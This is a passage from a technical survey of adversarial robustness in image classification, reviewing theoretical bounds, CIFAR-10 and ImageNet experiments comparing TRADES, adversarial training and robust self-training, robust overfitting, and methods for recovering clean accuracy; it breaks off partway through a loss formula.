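In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) constructed, for any number of training examples n, a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and a perfectly accurate one is trivial to learn. They proved that every learning algorithm given n examples still averages less than 51% robust accuracy on these problems.

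Each input has d features, where d is log₂ n, rounded up, plus 7. The first d − 1 features are independently −1 or +1 with equal probability. An unknown function φ, chosen uniformly at random from all possible functions, assigns a label to each combination of these values. The last feature is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ, so its sign always equals the label.

- A perfectly robust classifier rounds the first d − 1 features to −1 or +1 and applies φ. Rounding undoes any change smaller than 1.
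- A perfectly accurate classifier outputs the sign of the last feature. It needs no training data.
- An adversary with a radius of δ can set the last feature to zero. The learner must then know φ's answer for the other features. If that combination was not in the training data, the examples carry no information about its label, and any guess is right half the time.

For n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the construction needs only 23 features. The first 22 have about 4.2 million possible combinations, and the training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. Even if the learner gets all of those right, its average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%.

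Inputs with different labels differ in at least one of the first features, so they are at least 2 apart. The classes are therefore r-separated with r = 1, and the existence theorem of Yang and colleagues applies. Separation alone does not make a robust classifier learnable.

Prach and Lampert also proved that a finite number of examples is always enough in principle. If inputs lie between 0 and 1 on each of d features and some classifier is robust at an ℓ∞ radius of δ, then 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d examples give the nearest-neighbour classifier at least 99% robust accuracy, on average, at half that radius. With 3,072 features and a δ of 0.105, about the largest that the measured distances allow for CIFAR-10, this comes to 37 × 10^3072 examples. The guarantee assumes nothing else about the data, so real data could need far fewer.

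Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the difficulty of learning a robust linear classifier depends on how far apart the classes are. When the classes are only just far enough apart for a linear classifier to separate them robustly at radius r, there are distributions on which every algorithm has a robust error of at least order d/n, where d is the dimension of the data and n is the number of examples. On the same data, the standard maximum-margin algorithm reaches a clean error of order 1/n. Many linear classifiers separate the classes, but only one does so robustly, and a learner can find it only by seeing enough examples near the edges of the classes.

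If the classes are further apart than robustness requires, the factor of d disappears. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved this with an adversarial version of the perceptron, a method that corrects a linear classifier after each mistake. The adversarial version finds the worst allowed change to each training example and updates the weights if the classifier mislabels the changed example. The robust error is then at most of order (D/γ)²/n, where D is the diameter of the data and γ is the margin that remains after the attack.

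CIFAR-10 does not fall into this easier case, even though its classes are 3.4 times as far apart in ℓ∞ distance as the usual radius requires. The result applies only if there is a linear classifier with a margin, and no linear function of the pixels classifies photographs well.

### How correct extra examples can raise clean error

A shortage of data can explain why robust training lowers clean accuracy, as well as why robust accuracy is low. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues proved in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that adding correctly labelled examples can increase clean error, even when some predictor is perfect on both clean and perturbed inputs.

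The setting is linear regression without noise, where the target is an exact weighted sum of the features. There are fewer examples than weights, so many sets of weights fit the data. The learner chooses the set with the smallest Euclidean length, which is a simple model of how training favours some solutions over others.

Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with target 1. The shortest weight vector that fits it is (0, 0, 1). Adding the input (1, 1, 0), with its correct target of 1, requires the first two weights to sum to 1, so the shortest solution becomes (½, ½, 1). The first weight is closer to its true value, but the second, which was right, is now wrong.

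The effect on clean error depends on how much each feature varies. If the features are independent with mean zero, the expected squared error is each weight's squared error times that feature's variance, added up. With variances of 1 and 10 for the first two features, the error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. With equal variances of 1, it falls from 1 to 0.5. In general, for true weights θ₁ and θ₂ with a positive sum and variances λ₁ and λ₂, the extra example increases the error exactly when

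λ₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > λ₁(3θ₁ − θ₂).

A third input, such as (1, −1, 0), would determine all the weights and reduce the error to zero, so the harm occurs only while the data leaves some weights undetermined. In this model, adversarial training adds perturbed copies of the training inputs, which determine the predictor in some directions and can distort it in others.

### Removing the cost with unlabelled data

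Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training (RST) removes this cost in the linear model. The full method has two steps:

1. Train a predictor in the ordinary way on the labelled examples and use it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs.
2. Train a second predictor for accuracy and robustness on both sets.

In the linear example, the second step fits all the labelled inputs exactly, including the added one, while keeping its outputs on typical inputs as close as possible to the first predictor's. The second feature varies most across the unlabelled inputs, so the method changes its weight least. The resulting weights are (10/11, 1/11, 1), with a clean error of only 0.09.

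The proof is geometric. The true weights satisfy every constraint that the second step imposes, so moving from the ordinary solution to the nearest point that satisfies those constraints cannot increase the distance to the true weights, if distance is measured by clean error on typical inputs. With unlimited unlabelled inputs and no noise, RST's clean error therefore never exceeds that of the ordinary solution, and its robust error equals its clean error.

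Raghunathan and colleagues also tested the method on CIFAR-10, using a WideResNet-28-10 and 500,000 unlabelled images from the larger Tiny Images collection. The attack was 20-step PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
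| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| RST with adversarial training | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| RST with TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

RST raises both clean and robust accuracy compared with adversarial training, but at this radius its clean accuracy is still 3.4 points below that of ordinary training. The gap for adversarial training is 7.9 points. RST is 4.6 points below ordinary self-training on the same unlabelled images, which is a fairer comparison. At smaller radii, RST had higher clean accuracy than ordinary training at every labelled training set size tested.

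The gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training also shrank as Raghunathan and colleagues added labelled CIFAR-10 images. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, adversarial training helped clean accuracy on small subsets of the training data and hurt it on larger ones. Both trends can occur, with different amounts of data. Raghunathan and colleagues cite concurrent work by Min and colleagues, who proved for a simple model that, with small perturbations, the gap first grows with more data and then shrinks, until no tradeoff remains with unlimited data.

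### The law of robustness

A network may also need more parameters to be robust than to be accurate. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on how smooth a model with p parameters can be if it fits n noisy training examples with d features. If its average squared error on the training data is below the noise level by a fixed amount, its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

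√(nd/p),

ignoring logarithmic factors. About n parameters are generally enough to fit n examples, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded takes about nd.

The proof starts with one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. It assumes isoperimetry, a property of Gaussian and many other high-dimensional distributions, under which a slowly changing function has nearly the same output for almost all inputs. Such a function is unlikely to match random labels of −1 and +1, and the chance that it fits all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²), where d is the input dimension. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinct functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

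The law depends on the noise assumption, because a small model could represent a simple, smooth rule if the labels followed it exactly. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the hard part of a real dataset as noise, which would be a few per cent of MNIST. They also point out that the law does not apply to a method that stops training once the error reaches the noise level.

Bubeck and Sellke make a numerical estimate for MNIST that they call highly speculative. The dataset has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, but they estimate its effective dimension at only 15 to 150. Multiplying the number of images by the effective dimension gives an nd of about one to ten million. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million.

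Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust network for ImageNet needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks researchers had trained robustly by 2021 had 0.1 to 1 billion. The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. It assumes an effective dimension in the thousands and 14 million images, although the usual 1,000-class benchmark has about 1.3 million for training. Bubeck and Sellke cite another estimate of the effective dimension, about 40, which would give roughly 0.6 billion parameters even with 14 million images, but they doubt that such estimates suit their setting.

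The proved constants are also very weak. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the original bound with a factor of 1/512 in front of the square root. Even with Gaussian inputs and the most favourable noise level, the theorem forces a Lipschitz constant above 1 only when nd exceeds 262,144p. For a dataset with MNIST's 60,000 examples and 784 features, the model would need fewer than 180 parameters. The law therefore describes how size and smoothness should scale, but its formal bound does not restrict networks of realistic size.

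The law concerns training error and smoothness, not robust accuracy on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection open, and More and colleagues made one for squared error. Suppose a function has a clean training error of R and a Lipschitz constant of L. An adversary with radius ρ can change any output by at most Lρ, so the robust training error is at most (√R + Lρ)². The robust test error cannot be below the noise level σ². The gap between the two is therefore at least

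σ² − (√R + Lρ)².

With σ² = 0.04, R = 0.01 and Lρ = 0.05, this is 0.0175. Without an adversary, the same formula gives 0.03, so the gap in this formula comes from ordinary overfitting to noise rather than any difficulty specific to robustness.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives a version of the law that doesn't assume isoperimetry, in which the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order n^(1/d). More and colleagues then asked whether considering robust generalisation changes this bound on arbitrary data. They found that the order stays the same across all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, but that among functions with small error the bound also depends on the perturbation radius. For n = 50,000 images with d = 3,072 values each, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, and with an effective dimension of 20 it is still only 1.7.

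### Networks too small for the robust rule

In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved that a ReLU network can robustly fit N separated training examples of dimension d with about Nd parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the perturbation radius is less than a quarter of the gap between two classes. For CIFAR-10, Nd is about 154 million. But they also constructed separated classes on which no network has low robust test error unless its size grows exponentially with d. More training data cannot help a smaller network on these classes, because no smaller network can represent a good enough classifier.

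The construction resembles Prach and Lampert's. The inputs lie on a grid in the first d − 1 features, with neighbouring points at least as far apart as the required gap. The last feature is slightly above or below ½, depending on the label, so a single flat boundary separates the classes perfectly. An efficient algorithm can learn that boundary from a number of examples proportional to d. But an adversary can erase the last feature, so a robust network has to encode the label of almost every grid point.

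This is hard because there are so many possible labellings. A grid with 2 values on each of 100 features has about 10^30 points, and each can have either label. A network with a given number of parameters can produce only a limited number of these labellings, so some need an enormous network. Li and colleagues extended the argument to any kind of model whose VC dimension, a measure of how many labellings it can produce, grows no faster than a power of its number of parameters.

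They conjecture that this limit on networks, rather than existing training algorithms, causes low robust test accuracy, which is the opposite of what Yang and colleagues conclude. But they prove only that some classes need huge networks, and they warn that real data may have structure that makes robust classification easier.

One such structure is low intrinsic dimension. Photographs may lie near a curved surface with k dimensions, where k is much smaller than the number of pixels. Li and colleagues cite work that reduced MNIST images to about 10 dimensions. They proved that, for data on such a surface, a network can achieve zero robust test error against changes that stay on the surface if its size grows exponentially with k, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. They also proved that, for the hardest classes on some surfaces, the size must grow exponentially with k.

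This makes a large difference in practice. With the measured CIFAR-10 gap of 0.212 and all 3,072 dimensions, their lower bound for the hardest classes is about 10^345 parameters, ignoring a constant factor. Their bound for a k-dimensional surface is of order

(g√(d/k))^(−k/2),

where g is the gap between the classes. With the CIFAR-10 values, this is below one parameter unless k exceeds about 138, so it implies nothing for lower intrinsic dimensions. For MNIST, where the gap is 0.737, k would have to exceed about 425. The lower bound therefore gives no reason to think that MNIST networks are too small, and it restricts CIFAR-10 networks only if photographs vary in well over a hundred independent ways.

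### Memorised label errors

Networks trained in the ordinary way often fit every training label, including wrong ones, and still have high clean accuracy on new images, which is called benign overfitting. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues proved in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) that it can destroy robustness.

Suppose most inputs fall into small balls of radius ρ, each containing only one true class, and label noise flips each training label with a small probability. With enough training examples, every ball contains at least one mislabelled example. Any other input in the same ball is at most 2ρ away, so an adversary who can perturb inputs by up to 2ρ can move it onto the mislabelled example. A classifier that fits every training label gives the wrong answer there, so its robust accuracy on these inputs is zero. Its clean accuracy can still be near 100%, because it may be wrong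 only at isolated points.

With 1,000 equally likely balls and a 1% rate of wrong labels, the theorem guarantees this outcome with 95% probability given about 990,000 examples. More data makes the problem worse here because it adds wrong labels to memorise. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports a related result, in which fitting noise greatly increases adversarial error even though the true model is robust.

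Sanyal and colleagues inspected the training images that robust networks got wrong and found mislabelled images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 among them. Networks trained with adversarial training or TRADES failed to learn at least some of the wrong labels. They also failed to learn some unusual images that were correctly labelled, apparently because a rare kind of dog is hard to distinguish from a cat mislabelled as a dog. Sanyal and colleagues think that missing these unusual images partly explains the loss of clean accuracy, because learning them helps a network classify similar images in the test set.

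Sanyal and colleagues' theorem does not directly explain why ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are not very robust. No test image lies within seven times the usual perturbation radius of a training image with a different label, so a classifier could memorise every wrong training label and still be robust on all the test images. Sanyal and colleagues note that networks are much more vulnerable than memorised errors alone would make them, and that removing the wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust.

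### Enough data but too much computation

A learner may have enough examples to determine a robust classifier but no efficient way to compute it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed such a problem in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (2018). An accurate linear classifier is easy to learn from their data, and a moderate number of examples is enough to identify a robust classifier. But they proved that no efficient algorithm can find a robust classifier if the algorithm uses the data only through approximate averages, as many standard learning methods do.

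A simpler example has 1,000 features that are each −1 or +1, and the label is the product of the features in some hidden subset, flipped 10% of the time. As in Nakkiran's second construction, one tiny additional feature reveals the label. A classifier that knows the subset has 90% robust accuracy, and a few thousand examples contain enough information to identify the subset. But nobody knows how to find it in a reasonable time, and some cryptography relies on the assumption that nobody can.

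### Which of these problems resemble photographs

The constructions of Prach and Lampert and of Li and colleagues use labels that follow no pattern once the adversary has erased the tiny feature. If photographs were like this, a robust network would do no better than chance on new images. But the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained had about 46% accuracy on new images under attack, while guessing would give 10%. Visible features such as shapes must therefore be quite useful for classifying new images, so bounds based on arbitrary labels greatly overstate the difficulty of learning a robust classifier for photographs.

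The tiny feature is more realistic, because Prach and Lampert report that networks can classify CIFAR-10 well using only directions that contain very little of the images' variation. A robust network cannot rely on such features, so it has to learn a harder rule, though that rule is probably far more regular than a random function.

The Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues matches more of the evidence. It predicts high accuracy under attack on the training images, much lower accuracy on new ones, and improvement with more data, all of which occur on CIFAR-10. It also fits the results of RST, which raised the accuracy of adversarial training under attack by 12.7 points with 500,000 extra images that nobody had labelled by hand.

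However, each class in the model is a single round cluster of points, and a linear rule separates the classes. The model therefore cannot give a reliable estimate of how many photographs are needed to train a robust network.

Computational hardness is the most difficult obstacle to assess. Adversarial training already fits the CIFAR-10 training images under attack, so finding some robust classifier for those images is feasible. But many classifiers fit them, and one that is also robust on new images might be much harder to find. A large gap between training and test accuracy under attack could come from too few images or from a method that picks a poor classifier among those that fit. Comparing training methods on the same images can help tell these explanations apart.

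## Experiments comparing smoothness and generalisation across training methods

In 2020, Yang and colleagues trained networks with six different losses on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, and measured how accurate, robust and smooth each network was. They concluded that current methods either do not make the network locally Lipschitz enough, or do so but the network generalises poorly, doing much better on its training images than on new ones.

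On CIFAR-10, every network was a WideResNet-40-10 trained for 120 passes over the same images, and the adversary's ℓ∞ radius was 0.031. This is close to a controlled experiment, though robust self-training used a learning rate a tenth of that used by the other methods.

### The training losses

The six losses include the ordinary loss, adversarial training and TRADES. Yang and colleagues ran TRADES with its smoothness penalty weighted by β = 1, 3 and 6.

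The fourth, gradient regularisation, adds a penalty on how steeply the loss changes as the pixel values change:

loss(f(x), y) + β · ‖gradient of loss(f(x), y) with respect to x‖²

This takes little compute because it needs no attack. The implementation estimates the slope from the loss at two nearby points. But the penalty only measures the slope at the image. Suppose the loss rises by 1,000t² at a distance t from the image in some direction. Its slope at the image is zero, so there is no penalty, yet the loss has risen by 0.96 at the edge of the ball.

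Local linear regularisation also penalises this kind of bending. For a change δ, it measures how far the loss departs from a straight line:

g(δ) = |loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − δ · gradient at x|

It searches the ball for the change δ* with the largest departure, then minimises

loss(x) + λ · g(δ*) + μ · |δ* · gradient at x|.

The first penalty makes the loss straighter within the ball, and the second makes it flatter in the direction of δ*. In the example above, g is 0.96 at the edge of the ball, so this method would penalise the bend.

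The last method is robust self-training. Yang and colleagues left out its unlabelled images so that all methods learned from the same data. Without them, the loss is the ordinary loss plus λ times the adversarial training loss, as in their networks trained with access to the test set. They tried λ = 0.5, 1 and 2.

### Estimating smoothness

To compare the networks' smoothness, Yang and colleagues calculated their empirical Lipschitz constant on test images:

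average over x of [ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of |f(x′) − f(x)| / ‖x′ − x‖ ]

The ten-step search for the maximum works like PGD, except that each step follows the gradient of this ratio instead of the gradient of the loss.

Multiplying the local Lipschitz constant by the perturbation radius roughly estimates how far a network's outputs can move within that radius. The result is about 13 (425.71 × 0.031) for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 0.4 for TRADES at β = 6.

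### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results under ten steps of PGD. Each generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Empirical Lipschitz constant | Clean gap | Gap under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 425.71 | 6.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.74% | 21.32% | 28.53 | 14.16 | 3.94 |
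| Local linear regularisation | 91.44% | 22.05% | 94.68 | 8.56 | 4.50 |
| Robust self-training, λ = 2 | 83.87% | 41.75% | 23.80 | 15.86 | 43.54 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26.23 | 16.33 | 49.94 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 28.01 | 14.80 | 44.60 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55% | 46.63% | 22.42 | 14.23 | 47.67 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13.05 | 14.47 | 42.65 |

Adding the last column to the accuracy under attack on test images gives the accuracy under attack on training images. This is 93.5% for adversarial training and 91.2% for TRADES at β = 6, but only 25.3% for gradient regularisation and 26.6% for local linear regularisation. Models trained with the two regularisers therefore misclassify most attacked images even in the training set, so their small gaps do not show good generalisation. Adversarial training and TRADES give high accuracy under attack on the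 training images, but it falls by about half on test images.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Yang and colleagues objected that ten steps of PGD are too few to measure robustness. An appendix repeats the experiments with a stronger attack, which takes 20 steps towards each wrong label in turn. On CIFAR-10 this lowered accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 46.1% for TRADES at β = 6 and from 43.5% to 42.1% for adversarial training. Accuracy fell much further for local linear regularisation, from 22.1% to 14.6%, so part of its apparent robustness came from the weakness of the first attack. This put it below gradient regularisation, which scored 19.2%.

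### How much the generalisation gap explains

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave a clean test accuracy 10.3 points lower than ordinary training did. Only 0.2 points of that difference came from lower accuracy on the clean training images. The other 10.1 came from a wider gap between clean training and test accuracy.

This fits the diagnosis of poor generalisation, but it nearly restates the problem. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, any mistakes on test images must appear as a gap between training and test accuracy. The result shows that these networks are large enough to fit the clean training images while being trained for robustness, but not whether they do worse on new images because of too little data, the training method or overlapping classes.

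The split is quite different on Restricted ImageNet, where the adversary's radius is only 0.005 and the training set has about 258,000 images in nine classes. Accuracy under attack in this table was measured with the stronger attack.

| Training method | Clean training accuracy | Clean test accuracy | Test accuracy under attack | Empirical Lipschitz constant | Gap under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
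| Ordinary | 97.72% | 93.47% | 4.21% | 32,229 | −0.24 |
| Gradient regularisation | 91.12% | 88.51% | 60.61% | 887 | −0.16 |
| Local linear regularisation | 98.76% | 93.44% | 50.21% | 4,796 | −0.31 |
| Adversarial training | 96.22% | 90.33% | 81.91% | 288 | 8.27 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 97.39% | 92.27% | 79.46% | 2,145 | 6.61 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 95.74% | 90.75% | 82.00% | 397 | 6.35 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 93.34% | 88.92% | 81.90% | 201 | 5.28 |

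The network trained with TRADES at β = 6 had clean test accuracy 4.6 points lower than the one trained ordinarily, and 4.4 of those points came from lower training accuracy. Better generalisation could not have recovered those 4.4 points, because the network was underfitting its training images. With adversarial training, test accuracy fell by 3.1 points, about half from lower training accuracy and half from a larger gap between training and test accuracy.

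UCSD ML also mentions underfitting in its post on these experiments, and warns that making a network as smooth as possible is not optimal. Raising β from 3 to 6 on Restricted ImageNet halved the Lipschitz constant and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points, without making the network any more robust.

The MNIST results show that underfitting can depend on the size of the network. With a small convolutional network, TRADES at β = 6 classified only 97.5% of the clean training images correctly. With a larger network, it reached 99.6% on both training and test images, slightly above the test accuracy of ordinary training. Its accuracy under the stronger attack was 98.7%, and its gap under attack was less than one point. Local Lipschitzness did not reduce clean accuracy here, which is consistent with the theorem about separated classes, but MNIST is an unusually easy dataset.

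### Whether smoothness tracks robustness

On CIFAR-10, the methods rank in nearly the same order by smoothness as by accuracy under attack. Raising β in TRADES from 1 to 6 halved the local Lipschitz constant and added 4.9 points of accuracy under attack. Yang and colleagues concluded that robustness requires some local Lipschitzness.

But networks with similar local Lipschitz constants can differ greatly in robustness. Gradient regularisation produced almost the same constant as TRADES at β = 1 (28.53 against 28.01), but about half the accuracy under attack (21.3% against 43.7%). On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES at β = 1 had more than twice the constant of gradient regularisation but was 19 percentage points more accurate under attack. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Yang and colleagues cited the Restricted ImageNet result as evidence against their claim.

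This is probably because robustness also depends on the margin, which the constant leaves out. For example, dividing all of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's scores by 33 would lower its constant to 12.9, just below that of TRADES at β = 6, but its accuracy under attack would still be 0%.

The tables list no margins, so they cannot confirm that this explains the difference between gradient regularisation and TRADES. The averaging could also contribute, because two networks with the same average Lipschitz constant may have very different constants on the images near their decision boundaries. The ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant for each image would have been a better measure.

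With robust self-training on CIFAR-10, less smooth networks were even slightly more accurate under the stronger attack. As λ rose from 0.5 to 1 to 2, the local Lipschitz constant rose from 20.6 to 22.9 to 24.0, and accuracy under that attack rose from 38.2% to 39.3% to 40.1%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences this small may be due to chance.

The two measures should also correlate somewhat because of how they are calculated. The attack and the Lipschitz estimate both follow gradients within the same ball to find a large change in output. If the gradients are uninformative, both searches fail, and the network looks both smooth and robust. This doesn't explain the very large differences, such as 426 against 13, which are too consistent across datasets. The experiments therefore support the claim that networks whose outputs change very fast around the data are easy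 to fool, given the margins that training usually produces. They do not show that lowering the Lipschitz constant further would make an already robust network more robust.

### Adding dropout

Yang and colleagues then tried to narrow the generalisation gaps with dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. They dropped half the units on SVHN and a fifth on CIFAR-10. Each cell below gives the result without dropout, then with it. Accuracy under attack uses the stronger attack, and the gaps use ten steps of PGD.

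| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Empirical Lipschitz constant | Gap under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, robust self-training | 92.4% → 95.2% | 47.6% → 50.4% | 23.2 → 17.6 | 36.0 → 11.3 |
| SVHN, TRADES, β = 6 | 91.8% → 93.5% | 52.8% → 58.5% | 5.2 → 3.3 | 23.9 → 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 83.5% → 85.2% | 42.1% → 41.3% | 26.2 → 31.6 | 49.9 → 44.1 |
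| CIFAR-10, robust self-training | 83.9% → 85.5% | 40.1% → 38.7% | 23.8 → 34.5 | 43.5 → 33.1 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, β = 3 | 85.6% → 86.4% | 44.5% → 46.4% | 22.4 → 14.7 | 47.7 → 35.0 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% → 84.7% | 46.1% → 49.7% | 13.1 → 8.1 | 42.7 → 26.5 |

On SVHN, dropout improved every result in the table. Robust self-training with dropout came within 0.7 points of the clean accuracy of an ordinary network trained without dropout. The gap is somewhat larger when both networks use dropout, because it also helps ordinary training.

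According to the paper's introduction, dropout improves the clean accuracy, robustness and smoothness of TRADES and robust self-training. The CIFAR-10 results support this only for TRADES. With dropout, robust self-training became 45% less smooth by this measure and slightly less robust, and adversarial training also became less smooth and less robust. Both methods gained more than 1.5 points of clean accuracy, so dropout gave them the familiar tradeoff of slightly higher accuracy for slightly lower robustness.

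A narrower gap between training and test accuracy can also be misleading, because lower training accuracy narrows it too. For TRADES at β = 6 on CIFAR-10, the gap under attack shrank by 16 points while test accuracy under attack rose by less than 4, so most of the narrowing came from lower accuracy on the training images. Clean accuracy hardly changed and stayed about 9 points below that of ordinary training.

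The smaller changes may be partly noise. Yang and colleagues list two results for adversarial training on SVHN without dropout, one in the main comparison and one in the dropout experiment. Accuracy under the stronger attack is almost identical in both, but one has a clean generalisation gap of 2.8 points and a Lipschitz constant of 13.0, while the other has a gap of 5.1 points and a constant of 16.5. These differences could come from chance or a change of settings, and they are as large as some of the effects in the table.

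### Robust overfitting

A simpler remedy for the gap under attack is to stop training earlier. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tracked test accuracy throughout adversarial training. They trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes over the data, cutting the learning rate tenfold after the 100th and 150th passes. Test accuracy under attack peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as accuracy on attacked training images kept rising. They call this robust overfitting.

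This rarely happens in ordinary training. Test accuracy usually levels off or rises slowly however long training continues, so most researchers had trained until the end. The table compares each network at the point in training when it was most robust with the same network at the end of training, for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 (4/255 on ImageNet).

| Dataset and method | Accuracy under attack, best | Accuracy under attack, end | Clean accuracy at the best point | Clean accuracy at the end |
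|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, adversarial training | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.0% | 49.4% | 84.1% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

Using test results to choose the best point in training would be cheating, but Rice and colleagues chose almost as well using 1,000 images held back from the training set. On a smaller network, the point they chose had 53.1% accuracy under attack, against 53.3% for the true best point.

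They also tried other remedies on the smaller network, tuning each one and training to the end. None beat early stopping:

- Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, gave 51.2% accuracy under attack.
- Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave 50.9%.
- Penalties on the absolute or squared size of the weights gave 47.0% and 44.8%.
- Self-training with 500,000 extra images gave 52.9% on average at the end, with large swings from one pass to the next. Stopping at the best moment gave 59.8%, the only clear improvement on early stopping alone.

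Wider networks were more robust both at their best and at the end, but the drop between the two remained at every width.

Given these results, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in the experiments by Yang and colleagues seems to have been trained well past its best point. Its accuracy under attack was 93.5% on training images and 43.5% on test images. Stopping earlier would probably have narrowed this gap more than dropout did, and might have changed the ranking of the methods. In the results of Rice and colleagues, TRADES was slightly more robust than adversarial training at the end of training, but slightly less robust when both stopped at their best. Part of the advantage that TRADES seems to get from smoothness may therefore come from a slower decline late in training.

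Two NeurIPS reviewers asked Yang and colleagues to compare dropout with early stopping, and one kept a borderline rating partly for this reason. Yang and colleagues also trained without weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which may have widened their generalisation gaps. This probably does not fully explain the gaps, since even well-tuned weight decay did not prevent robust overfitting in Rice and colleagues' experiments.

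Robust overfitting explains low robust accuracy much better than it explains the drop in clean accuracy. On SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell sharply, so stopping early slightly lowers clean accuracy. The early-stopped CIFAR-10 network had 86.1% clean accuracy, while Raghunathan and colleagues got 95.2% from ordinary training of the same architecture. On ImageNet, both accuracies fell, but the results varied a great deal from one epoch to the next.

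### Later evidence on the two faults

Later attempts to make robust networks smoother have brought small gains. *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024) describes a method that works layer by layer, remapping the inputs to a narrower range. This can lower a linear layer's empirical Lipschitz constant, because the layer stretches some changes in its input more than others and the constant depends on which inputs actually reach it. In the supplement to the published version, *Data Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2026), the accuracy of an already robust ImageNet model under AutoAttack rose from 59.56% to at most 60.04%, and its clean accuracy stayed at 78.9%.

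This constant describes single layers, so it differs from the one Yang and colleagues measured, and reducing it further might have had a larger effect. Still, the half-point gain is consistent with the diminishing returns in their TRADES results. Once a network is fairly smooth, a lack of smoothness no longer seems to be its main problem.

The evidence for poor generalisation has held up better. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports training CIFAR-10 networks on 20 million additional images produced by a generative model. Without these images, the network was most robust after fewer than 90 of 400 passes through the training data, much as Rice and colleagues would have predicted. With them, it was most robust at the end of training, and stopping early made little difference. Short training runs left the network underfitted. Adversarial training overfits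 badly on 50,000 photographs but can behave much like ordinary training when it has enough images, so robust overfitting looks like a consequence of limited data rather than a fixed property of the method.

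## Training methods since 2020 that aim to keep more clean accuracy

Early stopping makes networks more robust but usually lowers their clean accuracy slightly. Since 2020, researchers have proposed many other changes to adversarial training to recover clean accuracy. They disagree about what causes the drop. Some blame decision boundaries that lie too far from the training images. Others blame a training target that contradicts the data, a conflict between the clean and robust parts of the loss function, or outputs that change too fast near the data. Another approach combines a robust network with an ordinary one.

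### Boundaries further away than necessary

In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off* (2022), Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that adversarial training makes the margin, the distance from an image to the decision boundary, unnecessarily large in certain adversarial directions. They argue that this hurts accuracy.

Suppose cats lie between 0 and 0.2 along some direction, dogs lie between 0.5 and 1, and the perturbation radius is 0.1. If the training dog nearest the cats is at 0.7, any boundary between 0.3 and 0.6 is accurate and robust on the training images. But a boundary at 0.55 misclassifies new dogs between 0.5 and 0.55.

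Their method, which an earlier version called *Helper-Based Adversarial Training* (HAT), adds examples with deliberately wrong labels. A helper example lies beyond an attacked training image in the same direction. In the example above, an attack moves a cat from 0.2 to 0.3, and a helper at 0.4 with the label "dog" keeps the boundary below 0.4. *Improving Adversarial Robustness* describes HAT as TRADES with an additional penalty, so the loss has the form

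TRADES loss + γ · loss(f(x̃), ỹ),

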